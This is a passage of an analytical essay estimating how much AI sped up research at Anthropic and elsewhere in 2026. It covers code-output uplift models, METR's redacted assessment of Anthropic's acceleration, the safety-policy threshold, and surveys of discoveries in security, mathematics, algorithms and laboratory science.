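All these results assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Under the simple formula, the uplift is below two only if real code output has risen less than fourfold, since 4^0.5 = 2. For that to be the case, the line count would have to overstate the real increase by more than a factor of two.

AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing code where mistakes are serious. To model this, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If people used to spend equal time on each, an eightfold rise in lines of code implies that they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is 2.49, the same as if the value of all code had risen 6.2-fold. When Kwa varies the original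 low-stakes share from 90% to 30%, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

Kwa adjusts for AI's wordier code using a rough central estimate, from METR's early-2025 trial, of 1.83 times as many lines. This reduces the real increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold and, with the uneven speed-ups included, gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase. Most of Anthropic's code already came from AI when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise.

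Commenters disagreed about how wordy AI code is. One guessed that it uses 25 to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps twice as many counting low-quality tests and other extra files. Another suggested estimating the difference directly by having AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much each sample shrinks.

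Low-value code could matter more. Suppose an engineer spends 71% of her coding time writing ordinary code by hand, at the old speed. In the other 29%, she builds extra tools 25 times faster than she could by hand, but they are only just worth the time she spends on them. Compared with before, her code output is:

0.71 + (0.29 × 25) ≈ 8 times

AI writes about 90% of her lines of code, but the total value of her work is no higher than before. In principle, then, Anthropic's eightfold and 80% figures are compatible with no increase in the value of the work.

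Kwa considers such extreme cases unlikely. People now write very little code by hand, so they must be getting some speed-up on their ordinary work too. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Kwa also points to METR's survey, in which technical workers reported an uplift of around two. But the extreme cases still show why the result depends on what the extra code is for, which can't be determined by counting lines.

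One commenter thought that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code. Such code may be very valuable to Anthropic because it attracts customers, but it doesn't advance research. People can also easily notice and aim for a higher line count, even if the company doesn't reward it. A programmer said his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

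The definition of a contributor adds some uncertainty. Anthropic counts everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average falls if sales staff begin to write a little code and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that this has much effect, but his colleague Nate Rush is less sure. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure.

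Kwa's central estimate, after accounting for these problems, is that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. He considers a figure below two unlikely but possible.

### What would a tenfold researcher look like?

For spring 2026, Redwood's estimate of about 1.5, Kwa's 2.5 and the staff's own median of four all describe roughly the same group of people. Kwa's formula shows what would have to be true for the highest of them to be right. If code is up eightfold and other work has doubled, research output rises by:

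8^0.5 × 2^0.5 = 4

So for the staff's answer to be right, AI would have to double their output of everything besides code, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. That is possible, but Anthropic's own accounts of weak judgement and poor checking make it doubtful for the average researcher. With the same amount of code, a tenfold gain would require 12.5 times as much other work, and neither company has published evidence of anything close to that.

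The figures therefore support Proposition A's upper limit better than its lower limit. A typical researcher at these companies was very unlikely to be ten times as productive with AI in the first half of 2026, and could well have been less than twice as productive. Averages and medians show little about the heaviest users, however. OpenAI doesn't report what its researchers achieve when they use more than $7,000 of AI a day, so a few of them could be well above the range.

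The gain was also rising quickly. If σ = 1 and all code is equally valuable, Anthropic's code counts imply an uplift of 1.6 in late 2025, 2.4 in early 2026 and 2.8 in the following quarter. An estimate from the spring may therefore be too low by the end of the year.

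## Has AI made AI progress itself faster?

If AI makes researchers at an AI company several times more productive, the company should also produce better models sooner. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

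### What METR was allowed to see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal surveys. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

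Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

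Even people who saw the missing evidence disagree about it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Everyone else can examine little besides the benchmark scores, so they have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

### Two years of progress in one

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so researchers can compare old and new models even when the old tests have become too easy. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

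METR expresses the gain in years because a model with twice the score isn't clearly twice as capable. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year, and the past year's progress would have taken nearly two years at that pace.

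Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR also analysed the data in other ways. Bot Mutiny gives the full range of results as 1.1 to 2.9, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), says almost every version came out at around two. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have started behind its rivals and spent part of the year catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

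The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest so far. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line drawn through such a jump is steeper, even if progress is no faster after the jump than before it. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. dprkay also allowed for a jump in one version and got 1.63.

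Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about six points above the company's old trend line. If six of the past year's 29 points came from a one-off jump, the other 23 would be about 1.5 times the old yearly gain. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored almost exactly on the old line. This suggests that much of the jump came from something specific to Mythos, such as its size.

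Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic removed, not on the scores that Anthropic left in. METR says the removed evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But readers who have not seen that evidence have only the public scores, which fit a speed-up of about 1.5 times nearly as well as one of two times.

The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a right answer. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI look much more capable than it is in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. His evidence is mostly about OpenAI and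 Google, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's result for Anthropic.

Benchmarks can also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR likewise found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

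### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used increasing amounts of compute throughout the period, but steady growth in compute was already part of the old trend. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had begun to grow faster.

Other causes are harder to rule out. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that these causes can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

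The 80% figure is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Part of the remaining evidence is that progress sped up around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Most of the rest comes from staff. One researcher said that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. Like the chemist who simulates thousands of compounds before testing a few, these researchers make up for scarce judgement by trying many ideas with little effort.

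The timing of a speedup in AI progress is, on its own, weak evidence that AI caused it, because a new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

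People were still in charge of the research at Anthropic. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Rodriguez reports that the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. People supervised that work, so Claude was closer to a steered agent than to an unaided system.

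As we would expect from Proposition B, AI that mostly assists people has about doubled the speed of progress, not increased it ten or a hundred times. But we can't infer from this how much faster progress would be without people, or how much further assistance can speed it up.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these answers little weight because respondents put little effort into them, Infobae reports.

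Even if every answer was right, the company would not make progress 12 times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In METR's July analysis, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood:

pace of research = labour gain^0.55 × compute gain^0.45

Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Kwa's uplift of 2.83, based on the eightfold rise in code, therefore gives:

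2.83^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.77

The last column of this table is based on Redwood's assumption that the third of AI progress due to larger training runs continues at its old pace.

| Source of the estimate | Staff uplift | Pace of research on algorithms | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's calculation from code, spring 2026 | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Staff poll, Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
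| Staff polls, Mythos 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

A true twelvefold uplift would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, which is just inside METR's range, so most of the gap between twelve and two does not mean that anyone was wrong.

The rest of the gap could come from how staff answered the polls. The formula requires the gain across everything researchers do, including reading, planning and talking to colleagues, but staff may have been thinking only of the work that AI speeds up most or of Cadillac tasks.

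The two figures also cover different periods. The polls describe October 2026, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year, and for most of that year staff reported much smaller gains. Research takes time to affect a finished model, so if staff did become 12 times as productive in the autumn, much of the effect would not yet appear in the scores.

### Could the twelvefold figure be right?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

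She argues that training compute is not growing any faster, so algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before to account for all of the acceleration. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms. This makes the exponent on labour 0.5, so the uplift has to be the square of the gain in pace, or about four to nine. Finally, she raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

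A simplified example that ignores computing power shows how the last step works. If each year of progress at the old pace makes the next discoveries take 1.5 times as much labour, and hiring makes the workforce 1.5 times as large each year, the pace stays the same. If AI then doubles the pace, the next discoveries take 1.5², or 2.25, times as much labour after a year, but the workforce is still only 1.5 times as large. To keep the pace from falling, AI has to become another 1.5 times as useful during that year, so an uplift of six at the start would have to reach nine by the end.

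The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the polls, but its result depends heavily on the starting pace. The table uses Redwood's assumption about larger training runs and leaves out Cotra's last step.

| Overall pace of AI progress | Uplift needed with Greenblatt's exponent (0.55) | Uplift needed with Cotra's exponent (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 (Ord's estimate) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
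| 1.8 (AI's share of a doubling) | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 (METR's central judgement) | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 12 | 16 |

METR's range for the pace is therefore compatible with an uplift of anywhere from twofold to well above tenfold. The size of the last step is also uncertain. METR did not observe diminishing returns strong enough to rule out further acceleration, so Cotra may be overestimating their effect.

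Kwa's method gives an uplift of only about 1.6 for late 2025 and 2.8 for the following spring. Gains of that size would have made overall progress about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, which is less than METR's central estimate for the year. His calculation covers only coding agents, so AI may have helped a lot with other parts of research. If it didn't, some of the measured acceleration must have come from something other than AI.

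Proposition A is therefore less secure for Anthropic in October 2026 than it was in the spring. If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, the researchers' uplift is near the top of the range of two to five. If Cotra is right, the uplift is about twice the top of that range, and people still direct the research. I would adjust much less under Ord's reading, which keeps the uplift near the bottom of the range.

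### What Anthropic told the public

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected, among other things, that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

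The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

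In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

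In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms the date. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic based this statement on the pace of progress at the time and on what it expected from its next models. Under the policy, an acceleration that the company only expects also counts, so the statement is not necessarily a second measurement of a doubled pace.

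### What forecasters had expected

Many forecasters had expected a much smaller effect. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. That was reasonable given what people thought about productivity at the time. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Under Greenblatt's rule and Redwood's assumption about training runs, that would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

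After METR published its assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered too aggressive, had placed a similar acceleration in early 2027, a few months later than METR's estimate. But the pace may still be well short of a threefold acceleration, which METR asked forecasters about in a 2025 pilot study and which is now the top of METR's own range.

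METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms would stop progress from accelerating further in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more information.

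## Has AI sped up discovery in science and mathematics?

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers one company working on one technology. If AI helps other researchers as much, new results should be arriving faster in other fields too. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which METR published in August 2026. They found that reports of software security flaws had risen sharply and that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat, but that algorithms were not improving noticeably faster than before.

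A single impressive discovery is weak evidence of acceleration, because people might have made just as many discoveries without AI. Cunningham and Rush plotted discoveries over many years and checked whether the line became steeper around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might begin to show. This method counts every public discovery, whether AI assisted a person or did nearly everything, and it doesn't depend on people admitting that they used AI. But it can't show why a line became steeper, and it misses discoveries companies keep secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

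### A surge in reported software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a program or make it crash. The last column of this table compares each 2026 count, projected to a full year, with the 2025 count.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
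| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

The rise across all software was smaller. By early August, the main US database of vulnerabilities had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025, a rate about 1.7 times as high.

AI clearly found many of the flaws in OpenSSL, which websites use to encrypt their traffic. METR could confirm 18 of the 39 as AI discoveries, and another nine came from people or groups with links to AI. Elsewhere, discoveries credited to AI account for much less of the increase. Of Microsoft's 1,927 disclosures, 26 mention AI. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, 15 of the 36 do, but the other 21 alone would put the yearly rate at nearly five times the 2025 rate. Some people may have used AI without mentioning it, and others may have searched harder by hand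 because they feared that attackers would use AI.

Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the second figure may catch up. If it doesn't, most of the new finds could matter little, or programmers could be fixing the flaws before anyone can exploit them, which would make the discoveries very valuable.

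OpenSSL's elevenfold rise is the clearest order-of-magnitude gain in the survey, although it started from only six disclosures in a year. People also did little of the searching, as Proposition B would lead us to expect. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Mythos Preview a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in a program. Some engineers with no formal security training left it running overnight and had a working attack by morning. People still had to choose the target and repair the flaw.

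### Mathematics before and after the autumn

Researchers posted an average of 368 new combinatorics papers a month in 2025 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before publication. The monthly number rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Because a paper may contain little new mathematics, Cunningham and Rush also counted solutions to problems that mathematicians had listed in advance.

One such list, by the mathematician Ben Green, has about a hundred problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, they and AI had solved two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a full solution, there would be about an 11% chance of at least this many solutions without any speedup. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the pace had slowed, and none of the 17 solutions came from AI.

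Cunningham and Rush found a clearer acceleration in solutions to the many problems that Paul Erdős posed, but the dates are unreliable. They took the year from the paper that each solution cites, although Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on these problems, warns against using those years to judge how quickly people solve them. The pace also rose in 2024, for reasons they can't explain.

This cautious verdict was soon out of date. By August, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. On September 8, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of a third, the Riemann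 hypothesis about prime numbers.

Two other lists in METR's survey need the same update. Both results solve problems on Stephen Smale's list of 18 for the twenty-first century, which raises the number solved from five to seven. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the Riemann hypothesis is also on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The most recent solution METR recorded for that list dated from 1998.

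The pace of Millennium Prize solutions has clearly increased, from one in 26 years to two in less than three months. But AI companies pick these problems because they are famous, so lists of famous problems are no longer a fair sample of mathematics. Less famous problems give better evidence of a general acceleration. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that OpenAI released more than 350 findings across many fields. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

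This is still far below the boldest forecast. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, though his count was not limited to long-standing ones.

It is also hard to know how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He wrote the 900-page draft without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, AI brought the answer forward by very little, even though people had been looking for it since 1859.

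### Why did algorithms not improve faster?

Cunningham and Rush collected seven long records of progress in algorithms, and none showed a clear acceleration.

| What people are trying to improve | Recent progress |
|---|---|
| Time to train a small language model (nanoGPT) | Five improvements credited to AI, a fairly small share of the total gain |
| Time to train an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
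| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, none credited to AI |
| Speed of Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022 to 2025 |
| Best known solutions to a public library of such problems (MIPLIB) | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia (Hutter Prize) | No new record since October 2023 |
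| Theoretical limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices | Exponent lowered from 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024 |

The seven records provide less evidence than their number suggests. Gurobi's figures end in 2025, before the date at which Cunningham and Rush were looking for a change. New records for compression and matrix multiplication are so rare that a few months without one provide almost no evidence about whether progress has sped up.

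Even so, the result puzzled them. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported that a simple model beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using very little computing. AI companies had also announced improvements to their own software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one part of the software that trains Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, which suggests that part had taken up about a twentieth of it.

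Cunningham and Rush suggest four reasons why some fields might have sped up more than others:

- **Money.** People may simply have spent more on AI to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them.
- **Difficulty.** AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, either because of the problems themselves or because companies trained it more on them.
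- **Secrecy.** Companies have good reason to hide a better way of training AI, but they usually have to disclose a vulnerability when they fix it.
- **Data.** Poor records can hide a real acceleration.

Spending probably also explains part of what happened in mathematics in the autumn, when OpenAI ran thousands of agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Secrecy looks more plausible as an explanation because METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while the public records barely changed. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help people develop frontier AI, so outsiders may be unable to make some of the improvements that its own staff can.

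AI may only speed up a field rapidly if a computer can easily check the answers, but that doesn't seem to be enough. Although this kind of checking is a common explanation for why AI speeds up some fields, it can't explain the differences in METR's survey, because a computer can also check a faster program or a stronger chess engine quite easily.

Even a steep rise in discoveries may not last. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares open problems to apples on a tree. A new model solves all the problems within its reach, and then few more are solved until a better model arrives. On this view, some of the problems solved in autumn 2026 could be a backlog that one generation of models cleared in a few months. But companies release new models often, and human discoveries bring more problems within reach, so overall progress could still look smooth.

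### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Few fields have lists of problems to solve, so researchers who study science often count papers instead. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

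The threefold gap is within the range in Proposition A, but it doesn't show that AI caused anyone to publish more. Ambitious scientists with plenty of money and data may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared scientists who had held similar positions early in their careers, but those scientists could still have differed in other ways.

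Researchers who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. In the study, 0.75% of papers did. If every paper had that same chance, whoever wrote it, someone with ten papers would have a 7% chance of having used AI at least once, and someone with a hundred would have a 53% chance. Researchers who publish a lot would then be common among AI users even if AI made no difference to their output. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

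Most of the AI in the study was also quite unlike today's assistants. The most common methods included older statistical techniques for classifying data and neural networks that recognise images. The study covers language models, but its authors call that part of the analysis preliminary.

Hao and colleagues' other main result is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread from their centre. Samples of AI papers spread 4.6% less than samples of other papers, apparently because scientists use AI where data are plentiful. This difference between the two kinds of paper doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.6%. But if more research moves towards data-rich topics, individual scientists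 could publish more while their field covers a narrower range of topics.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring the effect of modern AI. They looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of papers posted up to June 2024, then compared each author's output before and after the first sign with that of similar authors who showed none. Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on a biology server and 60% more on a social science one.

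These gains are below twofold, and they come from models that are now very old. They are also uncertain, because each person's AI adoption date depends on when they posted a paper, so a productive spell could look like an effect of AI. The largest gains, of up to 89%, went to authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that AI helped mainly with writing in English and may not have sped up the research itself.

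AI may also make weak research harder to spot. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Editors and reviewers who once judged papers partly by their prose now have to spend more time on the substance.

Brand (2026) analysed about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers in *Where is the acceleration of science?* The number of new papers in the AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other categories had sped up only slightly, if at all. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

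Brand found that authors who had posted a paper before 2020 now had their names on many more papers each year, but their output was almost flat when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If five people who each write one paper a year alone start putting all five names on every paper, each has five papers a year instead of one, although the group still writes five. This sort of change could account for some of the gain that Kusumegi and colleagues measured.

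Brand also asked AI agents to look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs. The mistakes they found seemed slightly more common in 2025 than in earlier years, though they should have become rarer if mathematicians were using AI to check their work. He suspects that many researchers were still not using AI for this, and that those who did had limited time to understand what it produced. His check came too early to cover the rush of combinatorics papers in 2026.

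A well-known study that seemed to offer much stronger evidence is unreliable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. In 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Why laboratory science may gain less

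A computer took about a day to certify the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a biologist testing a new hypothesis may have to breed mice and wait for them to grow old.

Agrawal and colleagues offer a way to think about such differences. They split the productivity of science, the ω in their growth equation, into four stages:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

Here α measures how often a team comes up with a research question, and β measures how well it turns existing knowledge into an idea. The factor γ is the chance that a particular design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

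In their main example, a team looks for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If each candidate has a chance γ of working, the team needs 1/γ tests on average. Suppose AI suggests better candidates and raises γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The team then needs about ten tests instead of 1,000, so the search becomes a hundred times more productive even though no test is faster.

The model therefore allows larger gains than Amdahl's law does. Doubling any one factor doubles ω, however slow the other stages are, and a tenfold gain in three of them would multiply ω by 1,000. But γ is a probability, so it can't rise above one. Better designs can at most double the productivity of a team that already succeeds half the time, though a team that fails 999 times out of 1,000 has much more to gain. Once every design succeeds, only faster testing would help at this stage.

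The formula also describes output per scientist, not how long a project takes. Suppose a team needs 100 one-week tests to find a drug candidate and then five years to test it in patients. If AI cuts the number of early tests to ten, the search takes ten weeks instead of nearly two years. The whole project then takes just over five years instead of nearly seven, which is only about 1.3 times as fast.

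The limits vary by field. In materials science, AI can search more than 10^60 possible chemical structures, but making and examining a material is slow and expensive. Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used 40 million simulations to search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the proposed materials did not bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that the group had been trying out new methods and had not set out to identify materials conclusively.

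In theoretical physics, AI may have little data to learn from, and progress often needs new concepts rather than a search through known possibilities. In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues also saw limits in mathematics, describing the researcher as the main architect who supplies the intuition behind a proof. That description has already become less convincing. Alpöge steered his project towards a promising approach, but Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics beyond his command.

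Blekhman makes the strongest case for slow progress in biology in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He responds to two papers in *Nature* about systems that propose and analyse research, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and the nonprofit FutureHouse's Robin. Both did in hours reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

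Blekhman replies that reading and analysis rarely hold a project up. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Scientists then have to get ethical approval, recruit patients, grow cells, breed animals and repeat failed experiments. If reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

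His best example is Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. To save time, the company built its own facility for animal experiments, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby.

However, the 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and Blekhman groups institutional delays, such as grant review, with biological ones, such as waiting for mice to grow. A scientist can work on other projects during either kind, so these delays make each discovery arrive later but needn't reduce the number a laboratory makes each year. Funders and universities could also shorten many of the institutional delays, as he recommends, but they can't make mice age faster.

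People who expect large gains argue that research need not spend as much time on experiments as it does today. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI might cut the time to design a drug from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. Amodei's virtual biologist would improve the slow steps too. AI could choose experiments that are more likely to work, robots could run many of them at once, and better simulations could replace some experiments.

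Agrawal and colleagues point out that company leaders may be too optimistic and can raise money more easily if investors share their optimism. Some of the leaders' figures are also a poor guide to the value of the work. Hassabis has described AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a billion years of doctoral research done in one year. Nobody would have paid for a billion years of that work, so the figure measures uplift on new tasks, as with the charts that nobody would have drawn by hand.

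Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison of AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. The comparison holds if AI only sends more candidates to the same laboratories, but not if it picks out the few worth testing. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposed checking this by testing a few candidates that the AI ranked low alongside those it ranked high and comparing how many succeed. The results would show whether the ranking raises γ in Agrawal's model. The same reader noted that the laboratory working with Robin had replaced some of the materials Robin proposed with ones that were quicker to get, so practical constraints were already shaping the research before the first test.

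### Are solved problems the right thing to count?

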